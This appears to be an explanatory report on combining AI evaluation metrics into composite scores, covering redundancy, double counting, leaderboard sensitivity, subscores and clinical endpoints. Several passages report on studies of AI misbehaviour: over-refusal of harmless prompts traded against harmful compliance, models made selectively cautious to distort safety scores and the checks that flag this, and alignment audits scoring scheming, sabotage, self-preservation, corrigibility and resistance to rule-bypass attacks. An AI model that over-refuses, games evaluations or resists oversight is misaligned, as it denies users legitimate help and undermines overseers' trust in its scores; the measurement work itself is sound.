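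A latent scale doesn't remove double counting either. If someone splits a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and enters them as separate benchmarks, the original gets about twice the weight, even though the models' answers haven't changed. Ho and colleagues suggest fitting the scale to individual questions instead, but many benchmarks publish only total scores.

### Regression on human ratings

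If a team has human ratings, it can weight the metrics so that the merged score predicts those ratings. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts with existing metrics and new ones that language models generate for the task. It standardises the scores, fits the weights, keeps the five metrics with the largest weights, and fits the weights again using only those five.

They use partial least squares because the metrics often correlate highly and may outnumber the ratings. Suppose two metrics correlate with the ratings at 0.50 and 0.45, and with each other at 0.95. Ordinary regression on standardised scores gives them weights of 0.74 and -0.26, so a better score on the second metric lowers the composite. Partial least squares with one component makes each weight proportional to the metric's correlation with the ratings, so the two metrics get 53 and 47 percent of the total weight.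 These weights are more stable, but they still double count near-copies, because each copy gets full weight.

When the language model was Qwen3-32B, the composites correlated better with human ratings than every baseline on all five tasks, with a tau between 0.15 and 0.38. With GPT-4o-mini, their tau on travel planning was -0.03, compared with 0.20 for asking the model for a single overall rating. Performance levelled off at about 80 ratings. With fewer, a chance correlation could give a metric a large weight.

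The same project also compared merging five metrics with keeping only the best one. On development data, merging raised tau on three tasks and lowered it on two. The largest rise was from 0.35 to 0.47, for product descriptions, but the confidence intervals overlapped on all three tasks that improved. These results are only weak evidence that the extra metrics were worth running.

### What does a team gain from merging?

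If two metrics measure the same construct with independent errors, averaging them reduces noise. Suppose they are equally reliable and correlate at 0.6. Each then has a reliability of 0.6, so 60 percent of its variance is real difference and 40 percent is noise. The average keeps all the real variance but only half the noise, so its reliability is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. This is the Spearman–Brown formula for two measures:

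reliability of the average = 2r/(1 + r).

Merging two metrics that correlate at 0.96 raises reliability only from 0.96 to 0.98. The pairs most likely to pass a redundancy threshold therefore have the least noise to remove. A pair that correlates at 0.6 would gain more from merging, but it wouldn't be a redundancy candidate.

The gain also depends on the metrics being equally reliable. Two metrics of one construct with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 also correlate at 0.6, but the average of their standardised scores has a reliability of 0.78, so the team would do better to keep only the first metric. If some of the agreement comes from shared error, the formula overestimates the reliability of the average. When 50 percent of each metric's variance is real and 10 percent is shared error, the correlation is again 0.6, but the average has a reliability of only 0.63.

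A composite can have high reliability without measuring one thing. Averaging twelve metrics with pairwise correlations of only 0.2 gives a calculated reliability of 0.75. Papadimitriou (2023), in *Statistical coherence*, cautions that Cronbach's alpha, the usual version of this calculation for several measures, rises with the number of indicators. Researchers recommend the Spearman–Brown formula for two-item scales, but *Measures of public attitudes towards science* notes that they don't recommend measuring a construct with only two items.

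Merging also reduces the number of statistical tests. If a team tests 12 unrelated metrics at the 5 percent level and nothing has changed, it has a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Testing each metric at 0.4 percent would bring that chance down to about 5 percent, but the team would miss more real changes. With one composite, chosen in advance, it can run a single test at 5 percent. Merging helps less if the metrics share most of their noise, because their false alarms then tend to occur together.

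A composite also saves the team from discussing the same trade-off at every release. G is better than H on citations but worse on groundedness, so the two metrics don't show which is better overall. With a composite, the team decides once how much citations should count relative to groundedness, though it may later forget that this was a choice.

### How closely can a composite follow its parts?

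Let s₁ and s₂ be two standardised metrics with correlation r. The covariance of their sum with s₁ is 1 + r, and the variance of the sum is 2 + 2r. So

correlation of the composite with either metric = (1 + r)/√(2 + 2r) = √((1 + r)/2).

Averaging two metrics instead of adding them doesn't change the ranking, because it only halves each combined score. *BenchScope* proves that no unequal positive weights can make the composite correlate more strongly with both metrics at once. Moving weight towards one metric raises its correlation with the composite and lowers the other's.

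The last column below shows how often the composite and a single metric would put two systems in opposite order if the scores were normally distributed:

| Correlation between the metrics | Correlation of each with the composite | Pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96 (BBH and MMLU-Pro) | 0.99 | 5% |
| 0.50 | 0.87 | 17% |
| -0.64 (MATH and MuSR, curated models) | 0.42 | 36% |

Averaging BBH and MMLU-Pro therefore preserves most of both rankings. Among the 188 curated models, an average of MATH and MuSR would reflect both rankings poorly. The formula is exact for Pearson correlations, but *BenchScope* uses Spearman correlations in it, so its limits are approximate for composites of actual scores.

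As more metrics are averaged, each one can correlate less with the average. If every pair of k metrics has correlation r, each metric's correlation with their average is √((1 + (k - 1)r)/k). For 12 metrics with r = 0.49, the average correlation in the physical-reasoning audit, this gives 0.73.

The same square root is the standard deviation of the average of two standardised metrics, so an average of closely related metrics spreads systems out more than an average of unrelated ones. Papadimitriou shows this with three pairs of indicators. The range of the average was 0.85 for a pair correlated at 0.66, 0.69 for a pair correlated near zero, and 0.41 for a pair correlated at -0.68. If a team then averages these averages, the pair correlated at 0.66 has the most influence unless the team standardises the averages beforehand.

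### Double counting

Suppose the support team averages the ranks for groundedness, citation accuracy and speed. Speed has a third of the weight, yet its correlation with the composite is -0.93, because the other two metrics give similar rankings and together outweigh it. Their correlations with the composite are 0.98 and 0.95. The European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards* suggests checking for this problem. It treats an indicator as dominant if its correlation with the composite is above 0.95, under-represented if it is between -0.3 and 0.3, and negatively related if it is below -0.3. Papadimitriou suggests considering whether to keep negatively related parts separate.

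The team could instead merge groundedness and citation accuracy first, standardise the result, and give it the same weight as speed. But the merged score correlates with speed at -0.98, so the two nearly cancel. The new composite correlates with each at only about 0.1, and small differences decide the order. Even with the double counting removed, the team still has to decide how much extra waiting a better answer is worth.

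For this reason, the OECD handbook doesn't recommend merging or down-weighting indicators based on correlation alone. It suggests a threshold above which a correlation is a symptom of double counting, but it also describes a case where two highly correlated indicators might each deserve full weight. The share of firms that use the internet and the share with a website, both indicators of readiness for online business, correlated at 0.88 but might still represent different aspects of adopting technology. Whether to merge or down-weight indicators depends on what the composite is supposed to measure as well as on the statistics.

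### What happened to two leaderboards

Navasardyan and Davtyan tested how much double counting affected their ranking of 51 models. They replaced each of the two substitute pairs (the two pointing benchmarks, and EmbSpatial and CV-Bench) with its average, which reduced 12 columns to 10. Each pair's share of the nominal weight fell from 17 to 10 percent, while the combined share of the other eight benchmarks rose from 67 to 80 percent.

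Twenty-two models moved by three or more places. MiMo-Embodied-7B fell nine places and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 fell eight, while GPT-4o rose nine and Claude Sonnet 4 rose eight. Models that were relatively weak at pointing moved up. The models' capabilities were the same in both rankings, so the moves show how much a model's position can depend on the choice of benchmarks.

*BenchScope* ran a similar test on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Removing MMLU-Pro left the ranking of 4,576 models almost unchanged by the usual standard, with a tau of 0.946, and nine of the top ten models stayed there. But the leader fell to fourth, and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places. A tau of 0.946 across that many models still means that the two rankings put about 280,000 pairs in opposite order.

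The researchers also drew 10,000 random sets of weights for the six benchmarks. The leader changed in 38 percent of them, and 23 different models came first at least once. When the weights were kept closer to equal, the leader changed in 12 to 19 percent of trials. The model that led under equal weights ranked only 441st on MATH.

Neither audit shows that its new ranking is the correct one. Navasardyan and Davtyan say that collapsing pairs is also a choice. It gives pointing as much weight as video reasoning, but a company whose robots mostly pick up objects might want pointing to count double. To call one ranking more accurate, researchers would need an outside measure of success, such as how well robots using each model complete real tasks, which none of the 12 benchmarks measures.

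Agreement with the old ranking isn't a good test either. *BenchScope* found that the four benchmarks that best reproduced the six-benchmark ranking were IFEval, BBH, MATH and MMLU-Pro, with a tau of 0.943. That set contains both members of the near-duplicate pair. The original average counted their shared ability twice, so a subset that also counts it twice can match it well. IFEval, MATH and MuSR, which *BenchScope* chose because they overlap less, gave a tau of 0.837 and kept only five of the original top ten.

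A change of leader may also mean little if the top scores are close, as they are for G, H and the ninth version. The European Commission guide recommends publishing ranks and scores with confidence intervals that reflect the choices behind the composite. The support team could vary the weights within a range it considers reasonable and report how often each version comes first. The exact weights would hardly matter if H led with almost all of them, but if the lead kept changing, the team would need to decide how much groundedness it is willing to give up for better citations.

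## What is no longer visible about failures after metrics are merged?

Groundedness and citation accuracy rank the eight versions of the support assistant almost identically, but they can still fail different answers. Suppose the team collects 1,000 answers from one version and marks each as a pass or a fail on both metrics:

| | Passes citation accuracy | Fails citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Passes groundedness | 845 | 55 |
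| Fails groundedness | 60 | 40 |

Of the 155 answers with at least one problem, only 40 fail both metrics, an overlap of 26 percent. The correlation across versions can still be 0.93 because it uses only each version's total failures on each metric. The totals here, 100 for groundedness and 95 for citations, would be the same whether no answers failed both metrics or 95 did. If a stronger language model halved the number of answers that fail only groundedness, only citation, and both, each metric would improve but the overlap would still be 26 percent. If every new version brought a similar improvement, the rank correlation would be 1, whatever the overlap.

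The two kinds of failure aren't independent, since only about 10 answers would then fail both. Some faults probably cause both kinds. But an engineer would start in a different place for each group:

| Group | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Fails only groundedness (60) | The assistant adds a claim without a source, such as an invented refund rule | Train or instruct it to admit when the documents don't answer the question |
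| Fails only citation accuracy (55) | The answer is right, but a link goes to the wrong help page | Repair the code that matches sentences to passages |
| Fails both (40) | The search step finds the wrong page, and the assistant cites it while guessing the rest | Improve the search index |

These causes are guesses until someone reads the answers, and the team needs both results to sort the answers into groups. If it drops citation accuracy, 55 answers with bad links count as good. If it averages the two pass rates, it gets 90.25 percent and can't tell what a new version has fixed. Repairing the 55 bad links would raise the average to 93 percent, but so would removing 55 of the 60 invented claims, which customers would probably care about much more.

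### Harmful compliance and over-refusal

Merging can hide even more when reducing one failure tends to increase the other. A chatbot may help with a dangerous request (harmful compliance) or refuse a harmless one, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (over-refusal). Making it more cautious usually reduces the first problem and worsens the second.

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models on about 1,000 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and about 600 toxic ones. The models' raw refusal rates on the two sets look nearly redundant, with a rank correlation of 0.89. But refusing is correct for the toxic prompts and wrong for the harmless ones, so the correlation between the two error rates is -0.89. The choice of prompts may have strengthened this relationship. The researchers picked harmless prompts that at least three leading models had refused, and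 they acknowledge that some may be debatable or even toxic.

Three releases of GPT-3.5-turbo illustrate how an average can conceal the trade-off:

| Release | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Toxic prompts accepted (%) | Average error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0301 (2023) | 57.4 | 5.3 | 31.4 |
| 0613 (2023) | 38.4 | 7.9 | 23.2 |
| 0125 (2024) | 12.7 | 37.9 | 25.3 |

Between the last two releases, over-refusal fell by 26 points and acceptance of toxic prompts rose by 30, but the average error changed by only 2 points.

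Newer studies have found weaker trade-offs. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports a rank correlation of only -0.10 between safety violations and over-refusal across 72 models. But within model families, more cautious versions tended to refuse harmless instructions more often.

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) reports a Pearson correlation of -0.03 between the rates at which 21 open-weight models refused harmless prompts and complied with toxic ones, and concludes that the two failures are effectively independent. But that figure is heavily influenced by one model, Airavata-7B, which refused 41 percent of harmless prompts and still complied with 12 percent of toxic ones. Without it, the correlation in the published results is -0.40. The rank correlation with all 21 models is -0.31, with an interval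 of about -0.66 to 0.15, so the data are compatible with either independence or a substantial trade-off.

The results may be mixed because models differ in two ways. Some are better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, which lowers both error rates. Some are quicker to refuse when in doubt, which lowers one error rate and raises the other. The effects of these differences may cancel out across many developers, while models within one family may differ mainly in how readily they refuse.

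A merged score can help to separate a real improvement from a shift towards refusal. *OPIUM* (2026) reports tests in which researchers steered Qwen2.5-7B towards refusal by changing its internal activations. The success rate of harmful requests fell from 32.5 to 14.1 percent, but the share of harmless requests that the model fully answered also fell, from 56.3 to 38.4 percent. The average of the shares of harmful requests resisted and harmless requests fully answered barely changed, from 61.9 to 62.2 percent. With the paper's own method, which aims to preserve harmless answers, that average rose to 66.9 percent. The merged score reflects this improvement, but it does not show the large shift towards refusal in the first test, which users would notice.

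Other ways of merging have the same problem. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) combines the two failures in an F1 score, which treats refusing a harmful request as a correct detection and refusing a harmless one as a false alarm. The formula is

F1 = 2 × correct refusals / (2 × correct refusals + wrong refusals + harmful requests answered).

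Suppose two models each receive 300 harmful and 500 harmless requests. One answers 30 harmful requests and refuses 30 harmless ones, for an F1 of 540/600 = 0.90. The other answers only 3 harmful requests but refuses 63 harmless ones, for an F1 of 594/660 = 0.90. A hospital and a creative-writing service might well choose different models, but they couldn't distinguish the two by F1 score alone.

### What a total hides in eight safety benchmarks

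Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected responses from 192 models to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 test items in total. Item response theory works much like the Epoch Capabilities Index, but with a difficulty and a slope for each test item instead of each benchmark. The researchers estimated each model's ability on every benchmark, then looked for shared factors among the 134 models with complete scores. A single factor explained 47 percent of the variance, and three explained 77 percent:

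| Factor | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB (refusing harmful requests), with OR-Bench-Hard (answering harmless ones) at the opposite end |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench overlap heavily, with a correlation of 0.89, so a plain average counts much of the same behaviour twice. Both correlate negatively with OR-Bench-Hard, at -0.67 to -0.77, so the strong trade-off that Cui and colleagues found also appears in a newer and larger set of models. Both studies used the hard prompts from OR-Bench. Al Hasan and Biswas report narrow intervals, which imply that they used the full set of 80,000 prompts. Most models rarely refuse these, which could help explain the weaker correlation they found.

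The benchmarks' names don't reveal this structure. Do-Not-Answer consists of harmful requests, but it belongs with TruthfulQA, and truthfulness is nearly unrelated to refusal strictness. Some statistical criteria favour two factors instead of three, and the researchers consider only "at least two" robust. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) cautions that AI benchmark data often differs from the human test data for which psychometricians developed these methods.

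A plain average can even rise when a model refuses more prompts indiscriminately. Five of the eight benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests, and OR-Bench-Hard tests whether they answer harmless ones. If a change made a model refuse 10 percentage points more prompts on all six and left the other two scores unchanged, the average would rise by (5 × 10 - 10)/8 = 5 points.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also tested when a composite is coherent enough to estimate from a few items. The average correlation among HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard is -0.18. With 25 items chosen separately for each model, the estimated ranking correlated at 0.79 with the ranking from the full benchmarks. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores raised the average correlation among the benchmarks to 0.78 and the correlation between the estimated and full rankings to 0.96. But the reversed composite measures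 strictness rather than quality. A model that refused every request would get the top score, even though refusing harmless requests is a failure.

Models with similar scores can also fail on different items. Among the 8,911 pairs of models, 41 were so closely matched that a 40-item test could not separate them on any of the eight benchmarks. Half of those 41 pairs still differed on at least 1,052 items. Some of these differences are noise, since repeated tests of the same model gave different results on 2.8 percent of Do-Not-Answer items and 25 percent of TruthfulQA items. If the other six benchmarks are as stable as Do-Not-Answer, noise would account for roughly 320 differences, less than a third of the 1,052.

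A total can also hide deliberate changes. The researchers told models they were being evaluated and instructed them to be extremely cautious, either on every HarmBench item or only on some. Caution on only some items hardly changed the estimated ability, but it produced unusual patterns, such as passing difficult items while failing easy ones. A check for these patterns flagged 90 to 97 percent of such cases, along with 10 percent of ordinary models. The check caught only 35 percent of cases where a model became cautious on every item, but comparing the model's score with its earlier scores caught most of those cases.

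Even a single benchmark score can combine results that measure different things. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) compared the correlations among HarmBench items with those in random data and rejected the idea of a single "harmful refusal" dimension. HarmBench includes direct requests, requests with background text, and requests for copyrighted material, and a model may handle these differently. Similarly, the research institute Ai2 says that results on WildJailbreak's harmful prompts are more closely related to safety, and results on its harmless prompts to general reasoning, so averaging them can obscure the difference.

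### Realism and variety in image generation

The standard metric for image generators was the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features of real and generated images. FID rises both when the generated images look wrong and when they are all alike, so FID alone doesn't show which failure occurred. The two failures can change separately, as can a model's accuracy and its calibration, meaning how well its stated confidence matches its success rate. Researchers therefore split the score in two.

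With only one feature, and a normal distribution for both sets of images, FID reduces to

FID = (difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)².

Suppose the feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in real images. Two generators match the mean, but one has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the other 1.5. Both have an FID of 0.25.

Sajjadi and colleagues proposed separate measures in *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018). Precision is roughly the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall within the generator's range. If "range" means within two standard deviations of the mean, the example gives:

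| Generator | FID | Precision (realism) | Recall (variety) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little variation | 0.25 | Almost 100% | 68% |
| Too much variation | 0.25 | 82% | 99.7% |

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues (2019) later refined the method for real images, which have many features and no simple range. They draw a sphere around each real image in feature space, just large enough to reach one of its nearest neighbours, and count a generated image as realistic if it falls inside any sphere. To measure variety, they swap the roles of the real and generated images.

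Measuring precision and recall separately is useful because the two kinds of failure need different fixes. A developer may need to change how a generator samples or trains if it keeps drawing similar faces, or restrict it to more typical images if the faces are distorted. That restriction usually raises precision but lowers recall, so a developer who sees only FID may not be able to tell which problem the generator now has.

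### Categories in alignment audits

Behaviours that correlate strongly across models can still need separate scores. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models in 904 realistic scenarios covering 37 behaviours, such as resisting flattery or accepting correction. The behaviours fall into six categories: honesty, safety, non-manipulation, robustness, corrigibility (accepting human oversight) and scheming. A judge model scored each scenario from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

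The results support a general alignment factor. Ninety-five percent of the correlations between behaviours were positive, and the first principal component explained 60 percent of the variance. Some of this may reflect general ability, since models' scores on the factor correlated at 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index. The researchers suggest that future evaluations could test fewer behaviours and use them as proxies for the rest.

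A single average would leave out important weaknesses. Robustness, or resistance to attacks such as attempts to bypass a model's rules, was the lowest-scoring category for 14 of the 24 models, including the top three. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which ranked first overall, scored 4.88 on safety but 4.03 on robustness. Mistral Large 3 scored 3.84 on corrigibility but 2.39 on non-manipulation. Within the scheming category, models averaged 4.58 on not favouring themselves but 3.12 on resisting long-term sabotage.

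Correlations can't reveal a weakness that all models share. Calculating a correlation removes each behaviour's average, so if every model lost one point on robustness, the correlations and the general factor would stay the same, even though developers would want to know about the drop.

A strong general factor doesn't mean that one score can predict individual failures either. In *Refactor Analysis*, Hardy (2026) used a single factor to reconstruct 200 public datasets of yes-or-no responses, with one number for each respondent and one for each item. The usual measures of how well one factor fits were only weakly related to how accurately it recovered the responses, especially those held back from the analysis.

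Some auditing tools keep the dimensions separate. In Petri, which Petrova and Burden used to find some of their scenarios, an auditor model talks to the model under test and a judge model reads the transcript. According to Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results*, the judge scores each dimension from 1 to 10 and cites the messages behind its scores. A high score is bad on most dimensions, such as "concerning", but good on a few, such as "admirable". Other dimensions measure the audit itself, including whether the scenario was realistic and whether the model recognised that it was being tested.

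A plain average of these scores would have no clear meaning. The documentation advises users to check the quality of the audit first, because a low "concerning" score means little if the auditor never set up a coherent scenario. By default, Petri also averages each dimension over repeats. If a model scores 1 in nine repeats and 10 in the tenth, its mean is 1.9, which could be mistaken for slightly imperfect behaviour in every conversation. Users can choose another way to combine repeats. The maximum would preserve the 10, but it tends to rise with the number of repeats, and a single mistake by the judge can inflate it.

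### Reasons to report fewer scores

Detailed scores are noisier than merged ones because each averages fewer scenarios. Petrova and Burden use about 24 scenarios per behaviour and 904 in total. If a model's scores vary across scenarios with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the 95 percent margin of error is about 0.5 points either way for its average on one behaviour and about 0.08 for its average over all scenarios. Many apparent strengths and weaknesses on single behaviours could therefore be due to chance.

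More scores also mean more false alarms. A team that tests 37 behaviours at the 5 percent level would investigate about two false alarms per release, and might start ignoring real problems.

People may also build explanations on weak results. Self-preservation was the only one of the 37 behaviours with a negative loading on the general factor, and Petrova and Burden suggest that this may reflect a fundamental tension between pursuing goals and accepting shutdown. But the loading was only -0.11, and self-preservation's most negative correlation with another behaviour was -0.26, with an interval of roughly -0.60 to 0.16 for 24 models. The direction is also unclear. Petrova and Burden take the result to mean that better-aligned models show less self-preservation, but if 5 is the best score for this behaviour too, a negative loading would mean that they show slightly more.

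Judges can also agree on an overall score without agreeing on the reasons. In the same study, people and the judge model gave similar overall scores to 50 conversations (correlation of 0.84) but agreed much less about which failure criteria each conversation met (F1 of 0.11, compared with 0.69 for the success criteria). A dashboard that broke the overall score down by failure criterion would have added detail that people mostly disputed. A judge's overall impression can also influence its separate scores and blur the differences between them, which is known as the halo effect.

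Al Hasan and Biswas found that reliability can differ greatly between two parts of one evaluation. Their two judge models' estimates of how often each tested model over-refused had a correlation of 0.99, but the correlation for harmful compliance was only 0.36. One judge estimated Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful compliance at 0.11 percent and the other at 1.12 percent. Merging the over-refusal and harmful compliance metrics would hide this uncertainty, but reporting 0.11 percent as a precise score for harmful compliance would also be misleading.

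These are good reasons not to publish every possible sub-score, and psychometricians test whether a sub-score adds information to the total before they report it. They are weaker reasons to discard the two original metrics in the support example. If the true rate of answers that fail only groundedness is 6 percent, a run of 1,000 answers should usually include between 45 and 75 of them. The team can't interpret a small change in that number, but it can be confident that the group exists. If the team split the 155 failures into 12 types with about 13 answers each, most changes in those counts between runs would be noise.

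### Keeping the detail under a headline score

A team can have one number for quick comparisons and still keep the results behind it. Suppose the next version of the support assistant makes fewer citation errors but invents more claims:

| Per 1,000 answers | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Headline: average pass rate | 90.25% | 90.25% |
| Answers with any failure | 155 | 155 |
| Groundedness failures | 100 | 140 |
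| Citation failures | 95 | 55 |
| Confirmed severe failures | 0 | 2 |

The average and the number of answers with any failure are both flat, but both component scores have changed by more than sampling noise would usually produce (about 28 and 23 failures). With only two component scores, the team can check both at every release. It should show them with intervals and keep the scoring rules fixed. If it has to change a rule, it should rescore both versions, as Meridian Labs recommends for Petri.

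For rare, severe failures, the team can set an alarm that sends every suspected case to a person, rather than wait for a statistically significant increase. If the assistant reveals another customer's address in two answers out of 1,000, the pass rate falls by only 0.2 points, which is easy to miss, yet even one such answer is a serious problem. If the automatic check wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless answers, the reviewer has about 10 extra answers to read per run. With 37 such alarms, that rises to about 370, so the team should reserve alarms for failures where a single case matters.

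A run with no severe failures doesn't prove that the system is safe. If 1,000 answers contain none, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, and if 200 answers contain none, it could be as high as about 1.5 percent. The report should therefore give the number of answers tested beside a count of zero.

The team also needs to read some ordinary failures. The 115 answers that fail exactly one metric are a good place to start, because they show where the metrics differ. The team could read 20 from each of the two groups at every major release. If 12 of 20 bad links come from the same bug, that bug probably accounts for between 39 and 78 percent of the group, which is precise enough to decide what to fix first. The sample should also include a few answers that pass both metrics, in case both miss the same problem.

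A sample can show which of two metrics or judges is right when they disagree only if it contains real disagreements. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* reports that one author read 50 cases described as disagreements between its two judges, and agreed with one judge in 47 and with the other in 41. These numbers add up to 88, so both judges must have matched the author in at least 38 of the 50 cases. At most 12 cases could show which judge is better when they differ. The support team can avoid this problem by saving both results for every answer and drawing its sample directly from the 60 and the 55.

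## When is merging justified?

Researchers in AI benchmarking, educational testing and clinical trials have all developed rules for when several scores can be combined into one. The rules are meant to prevent different mistakes, so applying them to the same pair of metrics sometimes leads to opposite conclusions.

### The OTBench audit

Wang and colleagues had to decide which of 54 metrics to merge when they built OTBench, a benchmark for AI models that work with tables. It has 56 datasets and three tasks: generating synthetic tables, filling in missing cells (imputation) and predicting a target column. The researchers ended with 20 scores, 11 of which average several metrics.

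They reversed the metrics on which lower is better, ranked the methods within each dataset, and correlated the pooled ranks. To estimate uncertainty, they resampled whole datasets 500 times. A pair became a redundancy candidate if its correlation was at least 0.85 and the lower end of its 95 percent interval was at least 0.70. The second condition excludes pairs whose correlation depends on a few datasets. However, they didn't resample methods, so the interval doesn't show how much the correlation might change when new methods appear.

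The researchers merged a candidate pair only if the two metrics also estimated the same quantity. After considering what each of the 29 generation metrics measured, they judged only nine removable, four of which were exact re-expressions of other metrics. Clustering had sorted the 29 into 17 groups, so keeping one metric per group would have removed 12.

| Metrics | Correlation | Decision |
|---|---|---|
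| Five measures of how closely synthetic values match real ones (fidelity) | 0.823 to 0.990 | Average them |
| R², root-mean-square error and its normalised version, in prediction | Above 0.999 | Average them |
| Absolute and squared error, in prediction | At least 0.85 | Keep them apart |
| Absolute and squared error, in imputation | 0.947 | Average them |
| Two classifiers that try to tell real rows from synthetic ones | 0.599 | Average them, but keep both available |
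| Authenticity and beta-recall | -0.973 | Average them with a third metric, but keep all three available |

The thresholds informed the researchers' decisions about merging but didn't determine them. The researchers kept absolute and squared error separate in prediction because squared error penalises one large mistake more than several small ones that add up to the same amount. A team concerned about large mistakes therefore has a reason to look at squared error separately. The same argument applies to imputation, but there the researchers averaged the two. They also averaged all five fidelity metrics, although only eight of the ten pairs among them were redundancy candidates.

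Merging is most questionable for the opposed pair, authenticity and beta-recall. Authenticity measures whether synthetic rows are new, while beta-recall measures how fully they cover the range of the real data. A model that copied its training data would do well on beta-recall and badly on authenticity. Wang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off and keep both metrics available, but they also average the two with global utility, which measures how useful the synthetic data is for training predictors. Global utility correlates at 0.872 with beta-recall and -0.881 with authenticity.

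If the three metrics have equal spread, these figures imply that the average correlates at about 0.97 with global utility, 0.88 with beta-recall and -0.84 with authenticity. Methods with more original rows therefore tend to have a lower average score, even though originality is counted as a strength in that score. Readers who want to judge originality need the separate authenticity score.

### Perturbation tests and the correction for noise

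Wang and colleagues also used deliberate changes to show that metrics which may look related can respond differently:

- Shuffling each column separately preserves the values in every column but breaks the relations between columns.
- Copying training rows can improve apparent fidelity while making memorisation worse.
- Filling gaps with typical values from each column can roughly reproduce the column's distribution without recovering the right entries.
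- Rescaling a classifier's probabilities without changing their order can alter its calibration but not its ranking of cases.

The shuffling test also raises a doubt about the fidelity average. One of the five metrics compares single columns, and another compares combinations of three. Shuffling leaves the first unchanged but should worsen the second. The two may rank current methods alike, but they don't estimate quite the same quantity. A new method that reproduced each column but not the relations between columns would score well on the first and poorly on the second.

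Noise can make metrics look more distinct than they are. The ten classification metrics had formed four groups, which covered right and wrong decisions, the quality of predicted probabilities, the ranking of cases, and calibration. When the researchers repeated this part of the analysis, using results from three random seeds to correct the correlations for noise, the first three groups joined at the same 0.85 cut-off and calibration stayed separate.

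Wang and colleagues treated this correction as a sensitivity check and kept all four scores. That caution seems right because the metrics all come from the same predictions, so they probably share errors, which can make such a correction exaggerate the overlap.

They also estimated that the four merged classification scores retain 96.4 percent of the variation among the original metrics, almost as much as the best four weighted sums would. The seven merged generation scores retain 79.7 percent, while the best seven weighted sums would retain 88.2 percent. But those sums would be harder to interpret because each would mix metrics with different meanings.

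### When does a sub-score add to the total?

Testing companies have to decide whether to report scores for parts of a test, such as mathematics and science, as well as the total. Haberman (2008), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, proposed guidelines based on prediction error. Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, explain the main one: report a sub-score only if it predicts a person's true, noise-free sub-score better than the total does. In symbols, the sub-score adds value if

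sub-score reliability > t² × total reliability,

where t is the correlation between the true sub-score and the true total. Each side is the share of the variation in true sub-scores that the observed score can predict. For the sub-score, that share is its reliability. For the total, it is t² reduced by the noise in the total.

Suppose a sub-score has a reliability of 0.70 and the total has a reliability of 0.90. If t is 0.95, the total predicts 0.95² × 0.90 = 0.81 of the variation, which is more than 0.70, so the testing company should report only the total. If t is 0.80, the total predicts only 0.58, and the company should keep the sub-score. The break-even value of t is √(0.70/0.90) = 0.88.

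The same inequality explains how average precision can predict precision at ten better than precision at ten predicts itself. Here, the total corresponds to average precision, the more reliable metric.

Sinharay and colleagues applied the criterion to a test for future primary school teachers, with 30 questions in each of four subjects. Only the mathematics score met it, with a reliability of 0.85, while the total score could predict 0.76 of the variation in true mathematics scores. The science score had a reliability of 0.72, but the total score could predict 0.79 of the variation in true science scores.

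Sub-scores based on fewer questions are less reliable. The researchers divided the mathematics and science questions into three similar forms, each with ten questions per subject. On the first form, 6,035 people had science scores in roughly the bottom quarter, which might have led a teacher to give them extra science lessons. But 34 percent of them scored above the bottom quarter on the second form, and 49 percent did on the third. Science scores on the first form correlated at 0.42 with science scores on the second, but at 0.50 with the second form's combined mathematics and science score.

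Many real tests have this problem. Sinharay and colleagues describe Sinharay's 2010 survey of 25 tests, which found that 16 had no sub-score with added value. On the other nine, only some sub-scores added value, even though the sub-scores averaged at least 24 questions. Simulations suggested that, to add value, a sub-score needs about 20 questions and a noise-corrected correlation with the other sub-scores below about 0.85.

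A testing company can also use both the sub-score and the total to estimate a person's true sub-score. One person who took the teachers' test scored 12 out of 30 in mathematics, far below the average of 19.4, but had a nearly average total. The mathematics score alone gives an estimated true mathematics score of 13.1, the total alone gives 18.3, and a weighted combination gives 14.4. For science, the combination predicts 83% of the variation in true scores, more than either score alone. A team with noisy scores for many kinds of failure could use the same method to avoid overreacting to one bad result.

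*Added Value of Subscores* (2026) points out that the criterion ignores sampling error in the estimated reliabilities and correlations it uses. Sinharay (2019), in *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing*, shows how to address this with statistical tests. Sampling error is a much bigger problem for a team with eight versions than for a testing company with thousands of test-takers.

### Combined outcomes in clinical trials

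Clinical trials often combine several outcomes, such as heart attack, stroke and death, and count a patient as soon as any of them occurs. More patients then have an event, so the trial can be smaller or shorter. *Making Sense of Composite Endpoints in Clinical Research* (Baracaldo-Santamaría et al., 2023) reviews three conditions that Montori and colleagues had proposed earlier for interpreting the result. The outcomes should matter about equally to patients, occur about equally often, and respond similarly to the treatment.

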